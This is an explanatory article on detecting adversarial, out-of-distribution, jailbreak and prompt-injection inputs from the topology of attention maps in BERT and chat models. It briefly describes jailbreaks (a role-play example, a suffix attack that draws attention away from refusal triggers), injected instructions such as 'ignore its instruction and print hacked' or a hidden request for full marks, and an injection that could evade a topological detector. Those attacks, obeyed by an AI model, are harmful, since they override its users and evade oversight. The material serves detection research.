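# Detecting adversarial, out-of-distribution and jailbreak inputs from the topology of attention maps

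## What is an attention map, and what is its topology?

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, compute many attention maps as they process a text. An attention map is a square table in which each entry records how much one piece of the text draws on another. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies the properties a shape keeps when it is bent or stretched, such as how many separate pieces and holes it has. In *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) treated the attention maps of BERT, a language model from Google, as networks, measured the shape of those networks, and used the measurements to tell machine-written text from human text.

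Later work applied the same measurements to security. Adversarial inputs are designed to cause errors, out-of-distribution inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data, and jailbreak inputs bypass its safety training. If such inputs produce attention maps with an unusual shape, a detector could flag them before anyone relies on the output.

### Tokens, layers and heads

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 30,000 entries for BERT). BERT also adds a token at the front of every input, whose final state serves as a summary of the whole text, and a separator token that marks the end of a sentence or passage. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's vector using information from other tokens. Attention heads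 gather this information, and each layer runs several of them in parallel. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described two sizes of the model. The smaller one, BERT-base, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one text produces 144 attention maps, one per head. Most experiments on the topology of attention use a model of about this size.

The formula inside each head comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

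A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K are matrices with one row per token. A token's row in Q, its query, encodes what information is relevant to it, and its row in K, its key, encodes what information it provides. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The resulting matrix, A, is the attention map. The head uses its weights to combine a third set of vectors, the values, into an updated vector for each token.

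Row i of the map shows where token i gets its information. Every row sums to 1, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. When no token is useful to a head, the weight still has to go somewhere, often to the first token or a separator, which then acts as an attention sink.

In BERT's maps, every token can attend to every other, before or after it. GPT-style models, including today's chatbots, write from left to right and use causal maps, in which a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. A 20-token text then has nonzero weights in 210 of the map's 400 cells. The first row has a single nonzero entry, which is always 1, because the first token can attend only to itself, while the first column has a nonzero entry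 for every token in the text.

In a causal model, changing a word leaves the rows above it unchanged, whereas in BERT the change can affect the whole map. Jailbreaks and injected instructions are mostly a problem for causal models, so detection results on BERT may not hold for them.

### Why one cut-off is not enough

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with links between some of them. An attention map can be read as a graph whose points are the tokens and whose link strengths are the attention weights. Each pair of tokens has two weights, one in each direction, and most of the topological detectors keep only the larger.

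In a two-way attention map, softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every token is linked to every other token. If we ignore the weights, all texts of the same length therefore have the same graph. The graphs differ only after we remove the weak links, which requires deciding what counts as weak.

Kushnareva and colleagues showed how much the graph depends on the threshold, using the sentence "I love you", which becomes five tokens after BERT adds two of its own. In one head of the first layer, dropping links weaker than 0.2 leaves six links, which connect all five tokens and form two loops. A higher threshold splits the graph into two pieces with no loops, and a still higher one leaves five isolated tokens. The attention map doesn't determine which of these graphs is correct. In *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps*, a study of detecting security flaws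 in program code, Snopov and Golubinsky (2024) also describe the threshold as critical and hard to set.

Some methods still pick a single threshold. *HalluZig* (2026), which uses attention graphs to detect false statements in a model's output, keeps only a top percentile of the weights, on the grounds that the small ones are mostly noise. That is reasonable, but some of a detector's performance may then depend on which percentile was chosen.

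### Components, loops and voids

Persistent homology avoids the decision by going through all the cut-offs in order and recording what changes along the way. It starts with the points alone and adds links from the strongest to the weakest. Three sorts of feature come and go as it does so:

- A component (H0) is a group of points that links connect to one another but to nothing outside. At the start each point is its own component. When a link joins two components, one of them ends.
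- A loop (H1) is a ring of links around a gap. It appears when a link closes the ring. It ends when links across the middle fill the gap with triangles.
- A void (H2) is an enclosed hollow, like the space inside a pyramid built from four triangles.

The value at which a feature appears is its birth and the value at which it disappears is its death.

*Topological Methods in Machine Learning* (Coskunuzer and Akçora, 2024) gives an example with 35 dots spread along the outline of a figure 8 whose two rings differ in size. A disc grows around each dot, all at the same rate, and two dots count as joined once their discs touch. The dots form 35 components at radius zero, 11 at 0.4, and one by 0.7. The small ring closes at a radius of about 0.3 and its middle fills in at 0.9, while the large ring closes at 0.6 and fills in at 1.7.

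A persistence diagram plots each of these features as a dot, with its birth on the horizontal axis and its death on the vertical. The components all lie on the left edge because they were born at zero. The two rings appear at (0.3, 0.9) and (0.6, 1.7). A feature that dies almost as soon as it is born lies close to the diagonal, where birth equals death. Researchers usually treat such features as noise and the long-lived ones as real structure. Kemme and Agyingi (2025), in *Persistent Homology*, present this separation as the method's main attraction. It works for the figure 8, where the two dots far from the diagonal are the two rings visible by eye.

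In an attention graph, strength of attention takes the place of distance, so two tokens with a strong link count as close. A long-lived component is a token, or a cluster of tokens, with only weak links to the rest of the text. A long-lived loop is a ring of tokens with strong links around it and weak links across it. Detectors turn the diagrams into a list of numbers, such as the average lifetime of the components, before they score a text.

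The diagram describes the pattern of attention but does not record which token is which. If two words swap places in the graph and the connection strengths stay where they are, the diagram does not change.

### What the detectors are meant to catch

An **adversarial edit** is a small change to a text, chosen to make a model misclassify it. Suppose a classifier correctly marks "the film was a delight" as a positive review. An attacker replaces "delight" with synonyms until the classifier marks one version, perhaps "the film was a treat", as negative, though a human reader would see no difference in sentiment. We can expect such an edit to alter the attention maps because the new word has a new query and a new key. The query changes the word's own row, and the key changes every row that can attend to the word, since the weights in each row must sum to 1. Later layers then receive altered vectors.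 But the change may be small, because the attacker picks edits that preserve the sentence's meaning, and a synonym in the same grammatical slot may attract much the same attention as the original word. Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, were the first to test classifiers built on attention topology against such attacks.

An **out-of-distribution input** comes from a different source or domain than the data a model or detector was fitted on, and it need not be malicious. Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023), in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, give the example of a model trained on formal restaurant reviews that then receives informal social media posts. The model will still return an answer, but there is little reason to trust it. Vaswani and colleagues noticed that many attention heads seem to follow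 the grammar and meaning of a sentence. Text made of fragments and exclamations should therefore produce different graphs from text made of full sentences. By the same reasoning, new text that differs in topic but not in style should be harder to detect from its graphs.

A **jailbreak** is a prompt written to make a model produce output that its safety training forbids. A harmless example is asking a chatbot trained never to insult anyone to play a comedy pirate who insults every passer-by. *Attention Slipping* (2025) provides the most direct reason to look for jailbreaks in attention. It tracks an automated attack that appends a string of text to a forbidden request and improves the string step by step. As the attack progresses, the model attends less and less to the words that would normally trigger a refusal. The same shift occurs with other jailbreak methods and models.

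In **prompt injection**, a closely related attack with a different target, the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to judge the attitude of a sentence, where the text supplied as the sentence tells it to ignore its instruction and print "hacked". In a direct injection, the malicious user types the instruction. In an indirect one, the instruction is hidden in an email, web page or document that the model opens while working for someone else. For example, a student who knows that a language model will grade an essay might hide a request for full marks in it.

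Prompt injections also shift attention. Hung and colleagues measured how much attention the last token of the prompt, which most directly shapes the reply, gives to the original instruction. In certain heads, this share drops when the text contains an injection, and the attention moves to the injected instruction. They call this the distraction effect. Attacks with higher success rates produced larger drops. The effect can be very faint outside those heads. In a case study of automatic grading, *You should give me full credits!* (2026) averages attention over all layers and heads and finds that the injected sentence lowers attention to the marking rubric by only about 0.001, compared with 0.0002 elsewhere in the prompt.

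The distraction effect also seems to depend on the setting. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Hung and colleagues' detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark where the injections appear in the output of tools such as banking software. For most model families, the detector did little better than guessing. Kawasaki and Lee attribute this to the long, structured tool outputs, which violate the method's assumptions about where attention normally goes.

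These findings also leave open whether a topological detector would catch the attack. Both the slipping and the distraction effect concern *which* words receive attention, and a persistence diagram does not record that. If the planted instruction replaced the original one link for link, the diagram would stay the same. An attack shows up in the topology only if it also changes the pattern of links. That seems likely in many cases, since an injection adds tokens and competes with the original text for weight.

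### How to score a detector

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold set by its operator. The true-positive rate is the share of bad inputs that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of good inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much without the other.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. If three bad inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

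FPR95 is the false positive rate at a single demanding threshold. In work on out-of-distribution text, the usual threshold is the one that accepts 95% of the familiar texts, and FPR95 is the share of foreign texts that it also accepts. In work on attacks, the threshold is often the one that catches 95% of the attacks, and FPR95 is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lower is better in both versions.

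Bad inputs are usually rare in deployment, and none of these measures reflects how common they are. For example, a detector that catches 95% of bad inputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones might run on 100,000 inputs a day.

| Bad inputs per 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

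The detector is the same in every row. On a balanced test set, nearly all its alarms are real. When one input in a thousand is bad, it raises about 53 false alarms for each real one, and reviewers will soon stop checking them. For even half the alarms to be real when bad inputs are this rare, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Test sets are often too small to show whether a detector's false alarm rate is low enough for practical use. Kawasaki and Lee had 992 attacks but only 16 harmless samples from InjecAgent, one of the benchmarks they used. One false alarm among 16 samples is a rate of 6%, so a detector that raised none on those samples could still raise far too many in use.

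## How is a text turned into a topological score?

Nearly all detectors based on attention topology use some version of the pipeline that Kushnareva and colleagues built for machine-written text:

1. Run the text through the model and save one attention map per head.
2. Make each map symmetric, so that every pair of tokens has one weight instead of two.
3. Convert the weights into distances, so that strong attention means a short distance.
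4. Add links from the shortest distance to the longest, and record in a persistence diagram when components and loops appear and disappear.
5. Summarise each diagram in a few numbers.
6. Combine the numbers from all the heads into one score.

Most of these steps can be done in more than one way, and published detectors differ on them. A map of four tokens is small enough to show the effects of these choices.

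### From attention weights to a diagram

Suppose one head produces this map for the tokens a, b, c and d:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **b** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **c** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **d** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Token a gives b a weight of 0.7, while b gives a only 0.1. The usual rule keeps the larger of the two and subtracts it from 1:

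distance(i, j) = 1 − max(Aᵢⱼ, Aⱼᵢ)

Pollano and colleagues use this formula, and so does *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022), which follows up the 2021 work by applying it to judging grammar. The six distances are ab 0.3, bc 0.4, cd 0.5, ad 0.6, bd 0.8 and ac 0.9. They leave out the weights on the diagonal, which measure how much each token attends to itself.

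These numbers aren't ordinary distances. The path from a to c through b has length 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is less than the direct 0.9, and that can't happen between points in space. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) calls them pseudo-distances. Persistent homology still works because it only needs a value at which each link is added.

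At distance zero, the four tokens are separate components. Adding the link ab at 0.3 leaves three components, adding bc at 0.4 leaves two, and adding cd at 0.5 leaves one. At 0.6, the link ad closes the ring a–b–c–d, so a loop appears. At 0.8, the link bd divides the ring into two triangles, abd and bcd. Both triangles fill in because all their sides are present, and the loop disappears. The last link, ac, adds no lasting feature. The diagram has three components that end, at (0, 0.3), (0, 0.4) and (0, 0.5), one component that never ends, and one loop at (0.6, 0.8).

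The loop ends only because triangles fill in. Perez and Reinauer also tried a construction without triangles, which they call Ordinary, and there a loop never ends once it has appeared. In the example, bd and ac would each add another loop instead of closing one, and the diagram would show three loops, starting at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Perez and Reinauer set the death of every such loop to 1. In a graph without triangles the number of loops also follows from a formula:

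loops = links − tokens + components

With all six links present, this gives 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 loops. So at any cut-off, the numbers of tokens, links and components determine the loop count of an Ordinary graph.

The second construction, MultiDim, fills each triangle as soon as its three sides are present, as in the worked example. The third, Directed, skips the symmetry step, keeps both weights of each pair, and fills a triangle only if its sides don't all point the same way around it. Neither improved accuracy much. The test was CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, with a BERT model trained for ten passes over its data. The Ordinary classifier was right 83.0% of the time, MultiDim 83.2%, Directed 82.6% and BERT itself 82.2%.

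### Other ways to make the map symmetric

Perez and Reinauer compared taking the maximum of the two weights with taking their mean, minimum, or product. These rules give quite different diagrams on the four-token map.

| Rule | Components merge at | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.55, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.75 to 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | none |
| Product | 0.82, 0.85, 0.93 | none |

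The loop exists because a attends to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, with little attention in the reverse direction. Taking the maximum preserves these one-way links, while taking the minimum removes them, because two tokens are then close only if each attends to the other.

Perez and Reinauer conclude that the choice of rule isn't crucial, which holds for their grammar test, where the four rules scored between 80.8% and 81.5% after four passes of training, but not for film reviews. With a classifier design tuned on the grammar data, the maximum reached 88.8% on reviews and the product 54.2%, no better than always guessing "positive". Tuning the design to the reviews raised the product to 77.0%, still well behind. Length is a likely reason, since the reviews average 88 tokens against 11 for the grammar sentences. A typical weight in a review is therefore around 1/88, the product of two such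 weights is close to zero, and most of the distances fall just below 1.

The choice matters more for chatbots because their maps are causal, meaning that tokens attend only backwards. One of the two weights between any two different tokens is therefore always zero. Taking the minimum or the product gives zero for every pair, so all distances equal 1 and the diagram is the same for every text of a given length. The maximum returns the nonzero weight, and the mean returns half of it. Links in a causal map also cannot form a cycle, so the Directed construction should fill the same triangles as MultiDim but require much more computation.

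### Components and the minimum spanning tree

The links that merged the components in the example, ab, bc and cd, form the graph's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the tokens with the smallest total distance. This is true of every attention graph. Adding links in order of length and keeping only those that join two separate components is a standard way to build such a tree. The H0 part of the diagram is therefore a list of the tree's link lengths, and for a text of n tokens

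sum of H0 bar lengths = (n − 1) − M

where a bar is the span from a feature's birth to its death, and M is the total attention weight on the tree's links. In the example M is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8, and 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, which equals 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5. (Kushnareva and colleagues, who cut their texts to 128 tokens, write 128 − M. That agrees with the formula if the component that never ends counts as a bar of length 1.)

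The sum is small when each token has at least one strong link that helps connect the text, and large when attention is spread thinly. Both the sum and the number of bars, which is always n − 1, grow with the length of the text. Snopov and Golubinsky include the number of points on the diagram among their features, and in dimension 0 that feature is just a count of the tokens.

Bazarova and colleagues adapted the tree to causal models of 7 to 13 billion parameters to detect answers that the prompt doesn't support. They set all distances between prompt tokens to zero before computing H0. The bars then measure how far the answer's tokens lie from the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. In the example, if a and b are the prompt and c and d are the answer, c attaches at 0.4 and d at 0.5, for a total of 0.9. Dividing by the number of answer tokens gives 0.45 and removes the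 direct effect of the answer's length.

This adjustment raised the AUROC considerably. On questions from a conversational dataset, the tree of the whole map scored 0.60 and 0.75 on two models, while the adjusted version scored 0.89 and 0.90. On a set of longer questions, the whole-map tree scored below chance, at 0.37 and 0.38, and the adjusted version scored 0.76 and 0.65. At least for this task, most of the signal was in the links between two parts of the text, and summarizing the full graph obscured it.

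### Turning the diagram into numbers

The number of dots in a diagram varies from text to text, but ordinary classifiers need inputs of a fixed size, so each diagram is reduced to a fixed-size summary. Four summaries are common. In their formulas, bᵢ and dᵢ are the birth and death of feature i, and ℓᵢ = dᵢ − bᵢ is the length of its bar.

The Betti curve counts the features alive at each distance t:

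βₖ(t) = number of features in dimension k with bᵢ ≤ t < dᵢ

In the example, β₀ starts at 4 and falls to 3, 2 and 1 at distances 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. β₁ is 1 between 0.6 and 0.8 and 0 elsewhere. A detector samples the curve at fixed distances.

Bar statistics are simpler still and include the sum, mean, variance and maximum of the ℓᵢ, computed separately for components and loops. The three finite component bars in the example have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of about 0.007.

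Persistence entropy measures how evenly the total length is divided among the bars:

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σ ℓⱼ

For bars of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the shares are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, and E is about 1.08 with natural logarithms. Three equal bars would give log 3, or about 1.10, the maximum for three bars. The entropy doesn't depend on scale, so a text with bars of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 would also score 1.08, even though its links are far stronger. Detectors therefore usually combine entropy with other features. Pollano and colleagues add two "amplitudes", which measure how far the dots lie from the diagonal.

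A persistence image keeps more of the diagram. It replaces each dot u with a small bell-shaped bump φᵤ, multiplies the bump by a weight w(u) that can emphasise some regions over others, lays a grid over the result and adds up what falls in each cell R:

Im(R) = ∫ᴿ Σᵤ w(u) φᵤ(z) dz

Perez and Reinauer make one image per head for each dimension, or 288 images per sentence for the Ordinary construction and 432 for the other two.

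*HalluZig* computes three of these summaries from the same diagrams, so they can be compared directly. With attention maps from Meta's Llama-2-7B, persistence images gave an AUROC of 0.82 at spotting false statements in encyclopedia-style passages, against 0.76 for entropy and 0.75 for Betti curves. On news summaries the figures were 0.73, 0.51 and 0.69, which puts entropy roughly at chance. These are the best of several runs, and the diagrams track loops from one layer to the next instead of within a single map, so the ranking may not carry over to other detectors. The ranking is consistent with what each summary discards, since entropy reduces a whole diagram to one number.

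### The original detector and what it found

Kushnareva and colleagues computed three types of feature for every head, and only one of them needs a persistence diagram.

The first type counts structures in the graph at a few fixed cut-offs. On the symmetric graph, it counts components and loops. On the directed graph, it counts links, directed cycles (paths that follow the direction of attention and return to where they began), and strongly connected components (groups of tokens that can all reach one another by following the direction of attention). At a cut-off of 0.5, the four-token map has the links a→b, b→c and c→d, which form no directed cycle. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 adds d→a and creates one. In a causal map, the only directed cycles are tokens attending to themselves, so the counts of directed cycles and strongly connected components are useless there.

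Bar statistics, including the entropy, make up the second type.

The third type measures how close a graph comes to five patterns that are common in BERT: attention to the previous token, to the next token, to the first token, to the separators, and to punctuation. If E is the set of links in the graph and E′ the set in the pattern,

distance = √( links in only one of the two sets / (|E| + |E′|) )

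The distance is 0 for identical sets of links and 1 for sets with no link in common. At a cut-off of 0.5, the example matches the next-token pattern, so the distance is 0. At 0.4, the extra link raises it to √(1/7), or 0.38. Unlike a persistence diagram, these distances depend on which token is which. For example, a head that directs most of its attention to an attention sink at the start of the text will be close to the first-token pattern.

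A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, was then used to distinguish human text from text by GPT-2 and GROVER, two generators from 2019. The test sets were balanced, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Accuracy (%) | Web text, small GPT-2 | Product reviews, largest GPT-2 | News, GROVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Classifier on BERT's summary vector | 77.4 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
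| BERT, fully retrained | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Counts at cut-offs | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Bar statistics | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Closeness to the five patterns | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| All three types | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

A simple classifier trained on attention features from a BERT with fixed weights roughly matched a fully retrained BERT. That is impressive, though every method was wrong more than a third of the time on reviews and news. The bar statistics, which come from persistent homology, were the weakest of the three feature types on web text and news. The pattern distances, which use no topology, beat them on all three datasets.

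On web text, the sum of the H0 bar lengths gave 82% accuracy by itself. In some heads, this sum was smaller for human text than for GPT-2 text. By the spanning-tree formula, this means that BERT concentrated its attention more on the tree's links for human text. Kushnareva and colleagues also trained on output from the smallest GPT-2 and tested on three larger versions. The classifier based on counts lost less accuracy than any of the methods they compared it with.

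They then ran a probing analysis. For one head at a time, they trained a small classifier to predict some property of a sentence, first from the head's ordinary output and then from its topological features. With the topological features, the classifier could still predict the sentence's length and the depth of its grammatical tree for some heads, but accuracy fell sharply on most tasks that depend on meaning. This is to be expected, because the diagram doesn't record which token is which. A detector built on these features should therefore work best on inputs with an unusual structure and worst on inputs that are unusual only in their meaning.

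### Treating whole heads as points

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, instead use the heads of the last 15 layers as the points of the graph. They flatten each head's map into a list of numbers, so a text of T tokens gives every head a position in a space of T² dimensions, and two heads are close if their maps are similar. This yields one diagram per text instead of one per head. A long-lived component represents a head, or a group of heads, that attends differently from the rest.

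Mason and Anand computed the total component lifetime for answers by models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The average was 2.3 for common facts, 2.8 for true but surprising ones, 8.1 for plausible fabrications and 12.4 for obvious fabrications. The gaps are large, but they report only averages for this measure, without an AUROC or a measure of spread, and they present it as an illustration that their main argument doesn't depend on.

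### Scoring with and without labels

With labelled examples of good and bad inputs, the last step is ordinary classification. Logistic regression multiplies each feature xⱼ by a learned weight wⱼ, adds a constant c, and converts the total into a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(Σ wⱼxⱼ + c))

Perez and Reinauer instead feed their persistence images to a convolutional network, a type usually used for photographs. They trained it on BERT's own tasks, such as telling spam from real messages, so their attack test measures how often an attack fools the topological classifier, not whether the classifier can detect the attack.

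A detector trained on labelled examples learns the kinds of bad input it was shown. Pollano and colleagues argue that this won't work for out-of-distribution text, because nobody knows in advance what such text will look like. Their detector uses only in-distribution texts and measures how far a new text lies from them. Each text becomes a point with 1,728 coordinates, 12 for each of the 144 attention heads. They rescaled the coordinates so that every feature has the same spread, then tried two distance measures.

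The first is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class of familiar texts:

S(x) = min over classes c of (z − μc)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μc)

Here z is the rescaled feature vector, μc is the average of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. A text one unit above average on both gets a score of about 1.05. A text one unit above average on the first and one unit below on the second gets 20, although both texts are the same straight-line distance from the average. The method therefore detects unusual combinations of ordinary values, but it needs many texts. Pollano and colleagues estimated Σ from 1,000 texts, which is too few for a covariance matrix of 1,728 features to have an exact inverse, so the calculation has to rely on an approximation.

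The alternative is the straight-line distance to the k-th nearest familiar text:

S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

They set k to 5, so that one stray text among the familiar ones can't make a foreign text look normal. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it has to store the familiar texts and compare every new input with them.

Bazarova and colleagues compute their adjusted tree length for every head on a small labelled set, rank the heads by how well they separate supported from unsupported answers, and average the lengths from the best heads, using at most ten. They got stable results with only fifty labelled answers. They also tried a version without labels, which uses the four heads that are best at copying earlier text. On the conversational questions, this version nearly matched the labelled one with Llama-2-7B (0.89 against 0.90) but scored lower with Mistral-7B (0.77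 against 0.89).

### What the computation costs

Perez and Reinauer measured how long it took to turn a tokenised sentence into images and classify it. The Ordinary construction took about twice as long as BERT's prediction, MultiDim 20 times as long and Directed 70 times as long. They attribute the slowness to the conversion of diagrams into images, which ran on the CPU rather than the GPU, so better software would reduce these times.

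It would not change how the computation grows with the length of the text. A text of n tokens has n(n − 1)/2 possible links and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triangles for each attention head.

| Tokens | Links per head | Triangles per head |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,128 | 341,376 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 167 billion |

Experiments on BERT fall near the top of this table, but an AI agent that reads web pages and documents can easily reach the bottom row, where there are too many triangles to list. *HalluZig* gives the computation required for long sequences as its main limitation, even though it averages all the heads in each layer to reduce the number of graphs.

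Components take much less computation than loops, since a spanning tree needs only the links. Kushnareva and colleagues report that leaving out the loop bars and directed cycles made their method much faster and only slightly less accurate. Using fewer heads also reduces computation. Perez and Reinauer cut theirs from 144 to ten with no loss of accuracy, although they had to select the heads again for each task. The detector of Bazarova and colleagues uses only components and a few heads, and it ran about seven times faster than a rival method that has the model write one extra answer for comparison. A topological score is therefore practical for a long prompt if it is limited in these two ways.

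Such a detector still needs the attention maps, but the software that serves chatbots no longer produces them. A full map for 10,000 tokens has 100 million entries, or 200 megabytes at two bytes each, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need about 200 gigabytes for all its maps. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention on graphics chips, avoids storing full maps. It computes each map in small tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory, multiplies each tile into the head's output, and discards it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of efficient attention methods, explains that the output is exact and that memory use grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. Programs of this kind are the default in vLLM and SGLang, two popular systems for running language models, according to *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026).

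An operator who wants the attention weights has to compute them again. When Blum and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, the average wait between output tokens rose by 22.7%. Their modified version of FlashAttention raises it by only 4.9%, but it saves only the weights above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.01 would save at most 100 weights per row, however long the prompt is, because each row sums to 1.

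A topological detector can still use much of an attention map without its weak links, because the strongest links are added first. With a threshold of 0.3, the four-token example would keep the whole spanning tree and the loop's birth at 0.6, losing only the loop's death at 0.8. A score based on components would not change as long as every link in the tree clears the threshold. In a long prompt, some tokens may have no link that strong and would appear disconnected from the rest. *HalluZig* also discards weak links and still detects false statements, which is some evidence that the remaining links are enough. Blum and colleagues measured their program's speed, but not the accuracy of a persistence diagram built from its output.

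## What do the topological features respond to?

A detector based on topological features can flag an input only if the input changes those features. The features vary a great deal with the length of the text and with how much attention goes to a sink, both of which have little to do with the text's meaning.

### Attention sinks

Suppose a head in a causal model produces this map for four tokens, the first of which is an attention sink:

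| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Token 1, the sink, is at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the other tokens, which are all 0.9 from each other. Components therefore merge at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. When the links among tokens 2, 3 and 4 appear at 0.9, all three tokens are already linked to token 1, so each new link immediately completes a triangle and no loop persists. The diagram contains only the values of 1 minus the attention each of these three tokens gives to the sink.

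Now suppose 0.1 of token 4's attention moves from token 2 to token 3. Token 4 now draws on different content, but the diagram is exactly the same. In this example, a change in how the other tokens attend to one another affects the diagram only if it also changes how much they attend to the sink.

The same thing happens in any head where every token except the sink puts more than half of its attention on the sink. Each of these tokens then has less than half left for everything else, so every link to the sink is stronger than any link between two other tokens. The spanning tree is therefore a star centred on the sink, and the diagram has no loops. In a causal map, the average component bar then equals 1 minus the average attention to the sink.

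In BERT the separator often acts as the sink, and Perez and Reinauer found that the heads most useful to their classifier mostly attend to it. This attention can still be informative. A head that responds to some grammatical relation may put its weight on the separator when a sentence lacks that relation, so the amount of weight is a clue to the sentence's structure, though a much simpler one than the terms "loops" and "components" suggest. Heads without a dominant sink have richer diagrams.

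### Hallucination detectors on larger models

Most of the topological work on models with billions of parameters concerns hallucination, meaning output that is false or unsupported by the source material. These studies don't involve attackers, but they show what the features respond to in causal models.

The prompt-to-answer method of Bazarova and colleagues, called TOHA, treats a long spanning tree between the two as a sign that the model has made something up. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, extended the idea to computer programs. They had code-writing models solve standard programming exercises, ran each program's tests, and counted every program that failed as a hallucination. CodeTD computes six numbers for each head:

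- the tree length from the answer to the prompt, and from the prompt to the answer
- the total loop lifetime in each of those two directions
- the average attention that prompt tokens give to themselves, and the same average for answer tokens

A loop here is a path that leaves one prompt token, runs through the answer and returns to another prompt token. A classifier made of many small decision trees combines the numbers from all the heads. Voronkova and colleagues never split solutions to the same exercise between the training and test data, so the classifier could not rely on memorising which exercises are hard.

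On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the AUROC scores were as follows.

| | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | StarCoder2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the program | 0.585 | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| TOHA with a trained classifier | 0.781 | 0.775 | 0.737 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.806 |
| Self-attention averages only | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.834 |
| CodeTD, all six numbers | 0.864 | 0.816 | 0.825 |

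CodeTD beats both earlier detectors, but most of its performance comes from the self-attention averages, which involve no topology. Adding the four topological numbers changed the AUROC by −0.01 to +0.06 across six models and two sets of exercises, with an average gain of about 0.02.

The classifier also did worse when it was tested on a different set of exercises from the one it was trained on. With DeepSeek-Coder, training on MBPP, a second set of Python exercises, and testing on HumanEval lowered the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.724. Voronkova and colleagues suspect the prompt format, since the MBPP prompts include a worked example and the HumanEval prompts don't. If so, the features respond to how a prompt is laid out as well as to whether the answer is right.

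*HalluZig* tracks loops across the model's layers. It compares each layer's graph with the next using zigzag persistence, a version of persistent homology that allows links to disappear as well as appear. Between each pair of consecutive layers, it inserts a graph containing the links of both. Suppose the strong links in one layer form the loop a–b–c–d, and in the next layer the link ad vanishes while a new link ac closes the smaller loop a–b–c. The combined graph contains both loops, so the first loop ends there and the second begins there. A loop whose links all stay strong survives from layer to layer. The hypothesis is that true statements produce stable loops and hallucinations produce many short-lived ones.

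The method reached an AUROC of 0.82 on encyclopedia-style passages, compared with 0.72 for a simpler score based on self-attention. At a false-positive rate of 5%, however, it caught only 27% of the hallucinations. The full method, which tracks change between layers, scored 12.78% higher on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, than a version that computed ordinary persistent homology in each layer separately. The detectors for adversarial and out-of-distribution text use ordinary persistent homology, layer by layer.

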